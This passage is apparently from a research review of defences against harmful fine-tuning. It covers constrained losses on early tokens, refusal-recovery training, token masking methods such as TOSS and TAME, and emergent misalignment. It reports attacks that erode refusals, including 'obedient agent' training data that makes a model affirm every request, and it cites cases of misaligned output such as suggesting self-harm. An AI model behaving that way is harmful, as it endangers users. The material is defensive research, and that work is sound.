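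| GSM8K | 1.5% (25.5) | 3.3% (41.7) | 2.9% (41.6) | 2.0% (37.4) | 2.0% (2.1) |

The "obedient agent" examples teach the model to describe itself as absolutely obedient and to open every answer affirmatively.

The constraint clearly works on harmful data. Warm-up alone gave no protection against the 100 harmful examples, while the constrained loss kept ASR at 4.6%. For the Gemma model, ASR after the same training was 1.9% with the constraint and 81.6% without it. The strong constraint on the first five tokens is essential, since a uniform β of 0.1 left ASR at 86.2% on Llama. Applying β = 2 to every token was even safer but stopped the model from learning GSM8K at all. The experiments lack a control that applies the strong constraint to five later tokens instead of the first five.

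On harmless data, the constraint adds very little. With Samsum, warm-up alone lowered the ASR from 23.4% to 3.8%, and adding the constrained loss lowered it only to 3.2%. The 2024 paper's main comparison uses warm-up for constrained training but not for ordinary training, which makes the constraint look far more useful on harmless data than it is. On GSM8K, the constraint also reduced Llama's accuracy gain by about a quarter while lowering the ASR by less than one point. Some of the damage that other studies attribute to harmless data might also come from an abrupt start to training, so a fair baseline should include warm-up.

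All of these ASR figures count only responses that a GPT-4 judge scored 5 on a harm scale of 1 to 5, so they leave out milder harm.

### Refusals that begin partway into a harmful answer

The constrained loss protects the model's safety but leaves it shallow. Qi and colleagues also tried to make it deeper by training the model to refuse after it has begun to comply. A training response might start with the first line of a plan for breaking into a house and then switch mid-sentence to "I cannot fulfill your request."

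They built 256 triples of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. For each one they kept the first k tokens of the harmful answer and trained on

−log p( r | x, first k tokens of h )

The mask covers the harmful tokens, so the model learns only the refusal. The number of harmful tokens before the refusal, k, was zero half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. To preserve the model's other behaviour, the team mixed in harmless Alpaca instructions with answers from the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, weighting the safety examples 0.2 and the harmless ones 0.8.

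Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, and the retrained model 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the figures were 57.0% and 4.5%. The retrained model's divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, as intended. Its win rate against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, though a general win rate might not reveal a rise in over-refusal.

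The deeper refusals also survived harmless fine-tuning better. After ordinary training on Samsum, without warm-up, ASR was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model. They protected much less against the 100 harmful examples, which still raised ASR to 55.2%. Adding the constrained loss lowered that to 5.2%, which was no better than using the constrained loss on the original model.

### Why safety settles at the start

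Part of the explanation is that ordinary safety data contain no examples of a refusal after half a harmful answer, because, as Qi and colleagues point out, people don't naturally write that way. Reinforcement learning rarely adds such examples, because the model trains on its own responses. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful beginning from which it could learn to recover.

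Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, also explain why a model learns so little from the later tokens of an ordinary refusal. Once a model has written "I cannot fulfill your", it can predict most of what follows, even without safety training. They call this tendency to continue the same way autoregressive consistency. Formally, it means that after some position the base model gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε, for a small ε.

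The push on a target token's score is 1 − p, so a token to which the base model already gives a probability of 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01, while "I" at the start of a refusal might have a low probability and get nearly the full push. Lyu and colleagues prove a similar bound for supervised fine-tuning and for direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of refusals and harmful answers. Late positions contribute at most on the order of √ε to the gradient. An update therefore barely changes the predictions there, so the tokens stay predictable and the next update is small too. The proof requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of updates grows, so it covers only a limited total amount of training.

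Real models only partly fit the assumption. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening of a response, but only to about 0.5, not close to 1. At 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, and a refusal can be hundreds of tokens long. Lyu and colleagues note that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would work equally well. Much of the remaining push probably affects which wording the model uses, and so does little to teach it whether to refuse.

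Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose a different mechanism in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. They argue that later predictions depend on longer context, which dilutes their gradients, and that early tokens also receive signal from the loss on every token that follows. Safety training is therefore incomplete at later positions.

To find the unfinished parts, they look for "base-favoured tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. In harmful contexts they counted about 45 of these at the first few positions and 35 from the fifteenth on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were line breaks, punctuation and other formatting, and few were openly harmful words. This is fairly weak evidence of unfinished training. Probabilities add up to one, so there must be base-favoured tokens wherever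 two models differ, and the count was higher at the start than later on. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with an aligned model from the earlier Llama 3 release.

Their remedy seems to work. It penalises the scores of the 100 tokens the base model favours most in harmful contexts, and trains the model towards a target that exaggerates the difference between the aligned and base models. When given a harmful opening, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued it harmfully 0.5% of the time, down from 23.0%. But training on the 2024 recovery examples with an ordinary loss had already achieved 0.8% in the same test.

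Both accounts attribute shallow safety to the weak signal that ordinary training gives at later positions, not to a fault in one dataset or algorithm. Both imply that a developer has to train on harmful contexts deeper in the response. They differ on why the signal is weak. If Lyu and colleagues are right that the cause is predictability, a model should learn a lot from an unexpected token wherever it occurs. If the main cause were distance from the start, a model would learn little from ordinary training at token 80. The recovery examples put an unexpected "I cannot" up to 100 tokens deep, and 256 of them were enough to teach recovery. That favours predictability, though none of these studies directly tested the two explanations against each other.

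### First tokens in reasoning models

Reasoning models begin with a chain of thought, so their first tokens come before the answer. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that thinking first mostly doesn't make the opening less important. They fitted a linear classifier to the hidden state at the first thinking token of four open models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. It ranked a response that ended in refusal above one that ended in compliance 84% to 95% of the time. A classifier given only the token itself did little better than chance.

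They also cut off chains of thought after 20% of their length and sampled eight final answers from each. The answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. But 20% of a long chain of thought can be hundreds of tokens, so "early" here covers much more than the five tokens in the 2024 experiments.

To find the point at which refusal is lost, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, compared reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models of the same family. They measured how strongly each model's activations pointed in directions associated with refusing. This refusal signal was fairly similar in the two kinds of model while they read a harmful request, but it dropped sharply in the reasoning models at the first generated token. The size of the drop varied a lot between families, and it was small in the 7B Qwen model.

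Nearly all the reasoning models' responses started with "Okay" or "Alright", including those that ended in a refusal. When Yang and colleagues forced responses to start with a single safety-related word such as "Safety", ASR on the StrongReject test fell from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7B model. So the outcome can still be changed at the first token, even though it is predictable there. Forcing longer phrases did not consistently lower ASR further.

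SafePath, one of the safety recipes in the previous section, trains the model to produce such an opening itself. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, trained models to begin their reasoning about harmful prompts with the eight tokens of "Let's think about safety first". They applied no loss to the rest of the reasoning, so the selection was purely by position. Training took 4.1 minutes for the 7B model and 1.5 minutes for the 8B one. Harmful responses on StrongReject fell from 49.2% to 10.4% for the 7B model and from 37.3% to zero for the 8B one. The 7B model kept almost all of its accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, but the 8B model dropped from 90.4% to 84.0%, slightly below its accuracy after training on DirectRefusal.

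Yang and colleagues tried to get the same benefit with even less training. Their method, SafeToken, adds one new token to the vocabulary and places it right after the prompt, where the response begins. They freeze the whole model and train only the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it (4,096 of them for the 8B model), on 1,000 safety examples. The loss itself is the ordinary one, so SafeToken is selective about where to intervene and not about which tokens to learn from. Some of the results were:

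| Model and method | ASR on StrongReject | ASR on WildJailbreak | Refusal of harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 37.3% | 50.8% | 5.2% |
| 8B, SafePath | 2.6% | 0.8% | 74.8% |
| 8B, SafeToken | 2.2% | 23.2% | 11.6% |
| 7B, original | 49.2% | 52.7% | 13.2% |
| 7B, SafePath | 6.4% | 17.6% | 54.8% |
| 7B, SafeToken | 4.8% | 24.9% | 37.2% |

Position clearly matters for SafeToken. When the team trained an otherwise identical token to sit in front of the prompt, StrongReject ASR was 41.9% and 64.9%, worse than with no token. SafeToken also refused fewer harmless prompts than SafePath, though it still nearly tripled over-refusal on the 7B model. It was weaker against jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues suggest that jailbreak prompts make the model misclassify harmful requests before the response begins.

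SafePath's 54.8% on the 7B model matches neither of the two conflicting estimates in the previous section. Still, Ri and colleagues found a similar tendency across the safety methods they tested. The methods that reduced harmful answers did so largely by making models refuse more in general.

An opening can affect a model's safety and accuracy even if it isn't about safety. Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2026), in *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?*, studied stock phrases such as "Certainly! Here's a revised, well-reasoned…", which developers usually delete from training data. They fine-tuned three distilled reasoning models with such a phrase attached to 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples. For the 8B model, the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak rose from 60.0% with no phrases to 66.0% when half the examples had one, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.7% to 72.3% when every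 example had one. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge fell from 56.5% to 47.5%. The 1.5B model showed no clear benefit in safety or maths.

These differences are small for tests of about 200 to 300 questions with one training run per setting. With 200 questions, the standard error of the difference between two such percentages is around 5 points.

The proposed mechanism is also uncertain. Tomar and colleagues infer that words in the phrases dominate the updates because their loss was far higher than average, such as 9.2 for "Certainly" in the safety data against 3.6 overall. But the gradient on a token's own logit can't exceed 1 in size, and it is already 0.95 for a single token with a loss of 3, so a higher loss adds little. Their formula also attaches the phrase to the prompt, where fine-tuning normally applies no loss. In that case, the phrase could only work as context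 for the tokens after it.

Another approach trains the model's safety decision directly, without prescribing any opening words. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models become less safe only when their chain of thought is turned on. Its method therefore takes safety judgments from a safe model, which can be the same model with reasoning off, and uses them as an extra training signal for the decision the model makes before it starts reasoning. This fits Ri and colleagues' finding that the hidden state at the first token is much more informative than the token itself.

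### Where a fixed position falls short

The first tokens determine an answer's language, format and approach, as well as whether the model refuses or complies. If the task is to label a review as positive or negative, they are the entire answer. Li and colleagues left the first five tokens of every response out of the loss, which improved safety somewhat but reduced task performance. The drop in Llama's GSM8K accuracy under the constrained loss may have a similar cause.

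The right position also depends on how a model formats its responses. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write a short assessment of the request, then a decision, then the response. The aligned and unaligned models diverge throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and less afterwards. A rule that protected only the first five tokens would miss the point of greatest divergence, and in the distilled reasoning models it might preserve only the word "Okay".

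Harm can also start late in a response, as when a model writes pages of good code and then adds one offensive comment, an example from *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025). When given responses that began helpfully and had just turned toxic, four instruction-tuned models continued the unsafe text in 52% to 69% of cases. Fine-tuning can also cause damage late in a response. Li and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model, token by token, with a safe model and a deliberately unsafe one. The shift towards the unsafe model was strongest at the start, but it also appeared later, at words such as "crime" and at others that looked innocent.

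The constrained loss does little about this, because it trains almost normally from the sixth token on. A model fine-tuned on harmful answers can still learn their contents, even though the opening tokens are protected. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) avoids relying on position by constraining particular words in the vocabulary wherever they might occur.

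## Scoring tokens and leaving the risky ones out of the loss

A developer can score each token by how much damage it is likely to do and mask only the worst ones, instead of masking the same positions in every response. TOSS (token-level data selection for safe LLM fine-tuning) does this with two extra language models, one made harmful on purpose and one trained on ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

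### Why a fixed mask isn't enough

Li and colleagues began by measuring, at each token of the training data, the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the safe chat model it started from. They then subtracted the divergence between the fine-tuned model and a safety-degraded model, a copy they had trained on harmful answers. A large difference means that fine-tuning has moved the prediction at that token away from the safe model and towards the harmful one.

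This comparison produced the pattern described in the previous section, with the largest shifts in the first few tokens and others later on. It also led Li and colleagues to try masking the first five tokens of every response, which made the model somewhat safer but worse at ordinary tasks.

Their examples show why. The whole response to one multiple-choice training question is "D: advise people about safe driving in winter". Masking five tokens removes the letter D from the loss and leaves the model little more than "safe driving in winter" to learn from.

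### The score

TOSS uses two reference models, both made from the chat model that the developer wants to fine-tune. The safety-degraded model trains on about 10% of the red-teaming part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people tried to get harmful answers from a chatbot. The utility model trains on about 3% of OpenOrca, a large collection of ordinary instructions with answers. Both train with LoRA, and the basic method doesn't update either one afterwards.

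Write pₕ for the probability that the safety-degraded model gives to a training token, and pᵤ for the probability under the utility model. The score is the difference between the two models' losses on that token:

S = −log pᵤ − (−log pₕ) = log( pₕ / pᵤ )

A token with probability 0.6 under the safety-degraded model and 0.1 under the utility model scores log 6, or 1.79, which makes it a candidate for masking. A token with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 scores log 0.4, or −0.92, and stays in the loss.

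The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a token with probabilities of 0.006 and 0.001 also scores 1.79, even though it is very unlikely under both models. TOSS therefore avoids the problem with rules based on low probability alone. An unusual chemical name, for example, may be about equally unlikely under both models, in which case it scores near zero.

Adding and subtracting the starting model's loss splits the score into two parts. With p₀ for the starting model's probability,

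S = log( pₕ / p₀ ) − log( pᵤ / p₀ )

The first term is how much harmful training raised the token's probability, and the second is how much ordinary training raised it. A token that both kinds of training make more likely, such as one that often begins an answer, therefore gets little or no penalty. But the two terms may not count equally in practice. Li and colleagues trained the safety-degraded model at ten times the learning rate of the utility model, so it probably moved further from the starting point.

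TOSS takes the idea of comparing losses from work on pretraining. In *Rho-1*, Lin and colleagues trained a reference model on high-quality text and computed, for each token, the current model's loss minus the reference model's loss. They trained on the 60% or 70% of tokens with the largest difference, because the model had yet to learn these tokens and a good model could predict them. They did this partly because a model learns little from most tokens. When they continued pretraining a 1.1B model on mathematical web pages in the ordinary way, only 26% of tokens showed a clear fall in loss, while 51% had a low loss throughout.

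Selection raised that model's average accuracy on nine maths tests from 21.6% to 38.1%. Leaving many tokens out of the loss can therefore improve learning, but the selection rule doesn't measure harm. To account for harm, TOSS uses a harmful model as a reference and discards the tokens that the harmful model predicts unusually well.

### The cut

TOSS ranks all the response tokens in the dataset together and masks the riskiest 10%. Li and colleagues also tested a local ranking, which masks the riskiest 10% of each response, and found it much less safe. Local ranking leaves 90 tokens of a thoroughly harmful 100-token answer in the loss and removes a tenth of every harmless answer. Under the global ranking, harmful examples lost a far larger share of their tokens, and many harmless ones lost almost none.

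Even so, the 10% limit on masked tokens is tight. Harmful pairs make up about 20% of the examples in the main experiment, so if their responses were as long as the others, the mask could cover at most half of the harmful text. The red-teaming answers may well be shorter, in which case the mask could cover more of it.

A refinement, TOSS-Pro, improves the safety-degraded model before making the final mask:

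1. Score every token with the current pair of reference models.
2. Go down the ranking from the highest score, collecting the example that each token belongs to, until there are a fixed number of different examples.
3. Add those examples to the harmful training set and continue training the safety-degraded model on it.
4. Repeat, then score all the tokens again and mask the top 10%.

Two rounds of refinement raised TOSS's safety win rate on HEx-PHI from 87.5% to 91.1% and then 93.8%. Adding random examples instead brought no improvement. Refining the utility model in a similar way didn't help either.

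### Results against whole-response methods

The training data's 90,000 ordinary pairs came from SlimOrca, a filtered version of OpenOrca, and its 22,000 harmful pairs came from Anthropic's red-teaming data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models and used GPT-4o to judge the win rates against ordinary fine-tuning on all the data. They also measured attack success by searching responses for refusal phrases.

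Three of the baselines work on whole responses. SafeInstr adds harmful requests with safe replies to the training data, DSIR keeps examples whose word patterns resemble a chosen target dataset, and SEAL learns to rank examples by how well they serve both safety and the task.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: HEx-PHI win rate | HEx-PHI ASR | SlimOrca win rate | Llama-2-7B: HEx-PHI win rate | HEx-PHI ASR | SlimOrca win rate |
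|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50% | 87.0% | 50% | 50% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Random 10% of tokens masked | 65.0% | 82.7% | 48.0% | 49.2% | 87.3% | 52.7% |
| SafeInstr | 64.6% | 73.3% | 50.5% | 51.3% | 83.0% | 53.1% |
| DSIR | 60.8% | 73.0% | 53.8% | 57.0% | 76.4% | 52.0% |
| SEAL | 68.8% | 73.9% | 57.4% | 50.3% | 82.4% | 52.5% |
| TOSS | 87.5% | 54.5% | 68.4% | 69.9% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
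| TOSS-Pro | 93.8% | 43.6% | 68.9% | 74.4% | 59.1% | 60.7% |

TOSS beat every baseline on safety and on the ordinary task, for both models. The result also held with mathematical data. After training on 45,000 maths examples and 11,000 harmful ones, Llama-3 solved 63.0% of GSM8K problems with TOSS, 60.6% with SEAL and 58.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. Its safety win rate with TOSS was 93.2%.

The ablations support the main design choices, though Li and colleagues show most of them only as charts. Averaging the token scores over each response and dropping the worst-scoring responses entirely gave much worse results than masking tokens. Both methods used the same scoring models, so this comparison is the most direct evidence for working at the token level. Scoring with only the safety-degraded model improved safety but badly hurt performance on the ordinary task, while using only the utility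 model improved task performance but not safety.

Masking more tokens kept improving safety, but performance on SlimOrca rose at first and then fell as the mask began to remove useful tokens.

The same mask can also be used for different models if they split text into the same tokens. Li and colleagues applied the mask made for Llama-3-8B to two smaller related models. On HEx-PHI, the 3B model reached a safety win rate of 66.9%, against 59.3% for the best baseline. The 1B model reached 69.9%, against 66.1%, a lead half as large.

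### How safe are the resulting models?

The win rates make the TOSS models look safer than they are. By the keyword measure, Llama-3 still complied with 54.5% of HEx-PHI requests after TOSS and 43.6% after TOSS-Pro. On the other safety test, taken from Anthropic's data, ASR was 78.9% after TOSS and 76.6% after TOSS-Pro. The safety tables omit the original chat models, so readers can't tell how much of those models' safety TOSS preserved.

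Keyword matching probably exaggerates the harm, because a list of stock refusal phrases could easily miss refusals worded differently. When someone asked which addictive substances to put in food, the TOSS model replied in the voice of a children's entertainer, beginning "Oh no, little one!" and suggesting healthy snacks. GPT-4o's harm ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.18 after ordinary fine-tuning to 2.72 with TOSS and 2.09 with TOSS-Pro. This is a large improvement, but some answers were still harmful.

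False refusals stayed near 1% on SlimOrca, but SlimOrca consists of ordinary instructions. A model could answer nearly all of them and still refuse harmless requests that look dangerous.

Random masking is a fairer baseline for the win rates than 50%. On HEx-PHI, it already reached 65.0% with Llama-3, while it made no difference with Llama-2. Variation between training runs may explain some of this, since the same mask lowered Llama-3's ASR by only four points and Li and colleagues give one result per method. Compared with random masking, TOSS gained 22.5 points on Llama-3 and 20.7 on Llama-2, so its advantage was about the same in both families. SEAL gained 4 points on one and 1 on the other.

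### Does the detector recognise harm it hasn't seen?

The safety-degraded model is trained on red-teaming conversations collected by Anthropic, and the harmful examples in the dataset it scores come from the same source. The model may therefore be detecting the style of those conversations as well as their harm. TOSS-Pro increases the overlap by training the model on examples from that dataset before scoring it.

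Li and colleagues tested this once, by leaving privacy violations out of the safety-degraded model's training and adding harmful privacy examples from another dataset, made by Nvidia, to the fine-tuning data. TOSS still had a win rate of 90.8% on HEx-PHI, with an ASR of 53.0%. But they added the new examples to the usual data and measured safety over all kinds of harm, so the familiar red-teaming examples could account for most of that result. A stronger test would take all the harmful examples from a new source and report results for that kind of harm separately.

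TOSS, the basic method, depends heavily on detector quality. With Llama-2, its win rate on HEx-PHI was 69% when the safety-degraded model had trained on 1,300 harmful examples, 56% with 1,000, and 44% with 500, the last being worse than with no mask. TOSS-Pro recovered to about 74% from all three starting points, which is a good reason to prefer it, at least when the data contain plenty of harmful examples for it to find.

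The mix of data also matters. With 30%, 50% and 70% harmful data, TOSS's win rate on HEx-PHI stayed close to 70%, well below the 87.5% in the main experiment, but 4 to 10 points ahead of SEAL. If all responses were equally long, a 10% mask could cover only a seventh of the harmful text when 70% of the data was harmful. The stable win rate doesn't mean safety was stable, because the opposing model's training data also became more harmful.

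When the data contained no explicitly harmful examples, TOSS's win rate on HEx-PHI was 55.8%, almost the same as SEAL's 55.6%. TOSS still led on SlimOrca, 60.6% to 52.4%. So the large safety gains in the main table depend on having explicitly harmful answers to mask.

### A test by another team

Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared their method with TOSS and other baselines in *DataShield: Uncovering Risky Fine-Tuning Data Across LLMs Through Consensus Subspace Alignment*. They trained four chat models on the harmless datasets Alpaca and Dolly with 20% of the data removed or masked, and averaged the results over several random seeds.

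DataShield can remove whole examples or mask short segments. The segment version splits each response at punctuation, line breaks and spaces, so the boundaries don't depend on any model's tokenizer. It then runs the text through three safety-trained models and measures how closely the activations at each token resemble those for harmful answers and those for safe ones. A harmful word also affects the activations at every word after it, so each segment's score depends on the largest rise in this measure from one token to the next. Using the rise instead of the level reduced ASR on HarmBench from 14.1% to 9.4%.

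Their results on Dolly are worth averaging over the four models. In these tests, TOSS and SOT (which learns a weight for each whole example) computed their scores with the target model, while DataShield used only its three source models.

| Method | What it selects | HEx-PHI ASR | HarmBench ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 46.4% | 55.7% |
| SOT | Whole examples | 16.3% | 24.4% |
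| TOSS | Tokens | 20.3% | 30.5% |
| DataShield | Whole examples | 10.6% | 17.9% |
| DataShield | Segments | 9.5% | 21.7% |

TOSS clearly works on harmless data in this test, much better than the TOSS paper's own experiment on benign data suggests, but it didn't beat the best whole-example baseline. DataShield's two versions are the better comparison because they share a scoring method, and neither won on both tests. The segment version also scored slightly lower on ordinary instructions. These results are evidence against a general rule that finer selection works better. Finer selection may help mainly when harmful and useful text are mixed within the same response, or when an example-level filter would discard a lot of data.

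Moving TOSS masks between model families was much less successful. After Alpaca training, Qwen3-4B had a higher HEx-PHI ASR with a transferred mask (38.2%) than with none (32.1%), as did Gemma-3-12B (33.6% versus 24.2%). A transferred mask did help Phi-3-medium, lowering its ASR from 62.0% to 39.5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the failures come from differences in how models split text into tokens, although the models may also differ in which text makes them less safe.

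Scoring on the target model avoids this problem but takes more time and memory. Preparing about 14,000 Dolly examples for a 27B model took 675 minutes and 242 GB of memory across several processors with TOSS, and 118 minutes and 58 GB with DataShield's segment version.

### Emergent misalignment

Most of the harm discussed so far consists of complying with harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security holes may suggest self-harm when someone asks an everyday question about their life. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from a loss of refusals because the harm spreads to subjects that the training data didn't cover.

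Researchers usually measure misalignment with a short list of open questions. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least about 50 on coherence, a threshold that excludes nonsense.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the training data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly bad answers. The original model gave misaligned answers to general questions 0.1% of the time. The rate rose to 4% after training on insecure code, and to between 20% and 26% after training on bad medical, legal or security advice.

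Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly very large ones. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for response length.

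### Which words carry it?

Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, looked for the tokens responsible. They started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that other researchers had fine-tuned on fluent but wrong medical advice and released as a LoRA adapter. The adapter holds the whole change from fine-tuning separately from the original weights, so Masud and Parvez could switch it on or off, or apply only part of it.

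They ran 6,849 of the medical examples through the model with the adapter off and then fully on. A token's score is the change in the log of its probability:

s = log p(adapter on) − log p(adapter off)

A word whose probability goes from 0.1 to 0.6 scores 1.79. This is the first half of the TOSS score, with the misaligned model as the safety-degraded one and no utility model to subtract. The calculation needs no gradients. Masud and Parvez also computed the change with the adapter at a quarter of its strength and multiplied the result by four, to approximate the effect of the first small step of training. The two rankings largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.81.

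The top 5% of the 409,330 response tokens accounted for 32% of the total increase, and the top 10% for about half. Medical vocabulary was rare among the highest-scoring tokens. Words that make advice sound too certain, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", were 2.4 times as common there as in the data overall. So were words that play down a risk, such as "only" and "unnecessary". In a similar analysis of Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 2.6.

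The model may learn a careless manner from the advice and apply it elsewhere, which would explain this pattern. Rarity could also explain it, because uncommon words have more room to rise in probability, and the scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how surprising a token was to the original model. To separate the two explanations, Masud and Parvez grouped tokens into five bands of surprise and compared them within each band. In Llama, certainty words were still over-represented, by a median factor of 1.86. In Qwen the factor was 1.10, so rarity explains most of the pattern there. Their list of certainty words is also broad and includes "not", "can", "all" and "any".

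### Masking the high-scoring tokens

To test whether these tokens matter, Masud and Parvez fine-tuned a fresh, smaller model from each family on the same medical advice. They masked the 40% of tokens with the highest scores and compared the result with training on all tokens and with masking a random 40%. Each model then answered eight non-medical questions 100 times.

| Training | Llama-3.2-1B: misaligned answers | Qwen2.5-1.5B: misaligned answers |
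|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40% masked | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The drop is large in both families, and random masking produced no clear reduction. Masud and Parvez also divide the loss by the number of unmasked tokens, so masking doesn't simply make the average training step smaller. The scores evidently identify something the misalignment depends on.

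Masking the top 40% of tokens could remove most of what there was to learn. The top 10% alone account for half of the total rise in log-probability, so the top 40% must account for much more than half. On 200 held-out examples of bad advice, the Llama model's perplexity was 12.5 after masked training and 6.3 after full training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the masked model was about half as good at predicting the text. Qwen's perplexity was 14.4 after masked training and 5.8 after full training.

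Masud and Parvez point out that perplexity rose mostly on the intended words. Compared with random masking, perplexity in Llama was 3.7 times as high on certainty words but only 1.3 times as high on medical vocabulary. That is encouraging, but medical words were also masked less, which partly explains the smaller increase. They didn't test whether the models trained with masking could still do anything that a user would want from the medical data, or whether the models gave better medical advice.

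The most useful missing control is a mask that removes equally surprising tokens without using the scores. Such a mask can be very effective by itself. Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) used one in *Surprise Masking* to stop a model from memorising private information in code. They averaged surprise over every run of four tokens, using a public reference model, and masked tokens in the most surprising runs. When they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B with this mask, an attacker who knew the beginning of a private value could recover the rest 2.3% of the time, down from 66.3%. Random masks of the same size left the rate between 66% and 80%.

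The method also reduced harmless personal coding habits, such as adding unneeded brackets, from 23.6% of test tasks to 1.3%. So a mask can block an unwanted style without a model that identifies unwanted styles, as long as the reference model assigns its tokens low probability. This may also explain some of the TAME mask's effect.

The results also call for caution because the experiment covers one kind of bad advice, with one training run per condition, models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a single judge. The two masked runs produced 3 and 1 misaligned answers out of 800 each, so the reported reductions of 23 and 36 times could change a lot with another run. Masud and Parvez didn't test masks smaller than 40%.

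Early stopping is another way to learn less from the data, and it doesn't require scoring tokens. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models usually mastered the target task before they became misaligned. Stopping in time avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. Masking risky tokens would have to improve on these results to justify the extra work of scoring.

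### Adding safe data instead

The same kind of loss difference can select good examples to add. Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences that a company could build into a fine-tuning service. One was interleaving, which spreads harmless examples from a general dataset through the customer's data. Their improved version, Interleaving++, chooses the examples that misaligned models predict worst relative to an aligned model. With L for the average loss on an example's answer, the score is

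( L(misaligned) − L(aligned) ) / ( L(aligned) + ε )

where ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. The misaligned losses are an average over several models, none of them trained on the customer's data. Kaczér and colleagues adapted the idea from a method that Moore and Lewis published in 2010 for choosing language-model training data. They also removed refusals, which otherwise filled the top of the ranking and led to incoherent answers.

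The table averages the Qwen2.5-7B results over the four flawed datasets. The in-domain column shows whether the model still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, which again stands in for something a customer wants.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in-domain | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
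| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Interleaving | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The persona-vector method adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training, so that the weights are less likely to shift in that direction. Both this method and the KL penalty nearly eliminated emergent misalignment, but they also blocked much of the in-domain learning. Interleaving++ prevented almost as much misalignment without blocking much of that learning, and it used only 5% extra data. However, about one in eight of its general answers was incoherent, compared with 1% for the original model. Each figure comes from a single training run.

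This seems to conflict with the comparison by Azarbal and colleagues, in which simple mixing failed and a KL penalty was among the best methods. The amount of safe data was similar, with 270 examples (5% of 5,400) in Kaczér and colleagues' training set and 300 in Azarbal and colleagues'. The variety probably differed more. Kaczér and colleagues drew on a dataset covering many subjects, and Azarbal and colleagues also found that mixing worked better with broader data. The KL penalties also differed, because Azarbal and colleagues applied theirs only to safe examples, while Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the customer's data, where it directly interferes with learning what the customer is trying to teach. On arithmetic problems with the meanings of the operators swapped, Kaczér and colleagues' KL-trained model scored between 0% and 1%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38%.

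For emergent misalignment, the case for interleaving is currently stronger than the case for TAME. In the medical experiment, interleaving reduced misaligned answers from 19.8% to 1.5% without impairing in-domain learning. TAME achieved a similar proportional reduction on smaller models with a different medical dataset, but it doubled perplexity. Interleaving also doesn't require knowing what is wrong with the customer's data, while TAME requires a model that has already become misaligned from training on that data.

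### Token filters in pretraining

The clearest evidence that tokens can be a better unit to filter than documents comes from pretraining experiments at several scales. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep a model from learning medicine while letting it learn everything else, including biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to learn dangerous knowledge well enough to measure.

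The researchers trained a small classifier to label each token as medical or not, using the text on both sides of it. A second classifier, built on the same model, labelled whole documents. They then pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered text. One version masked the loss on medical tokens. Another, which they call removal, also replaced each of those tokens in the input with a placeholder.

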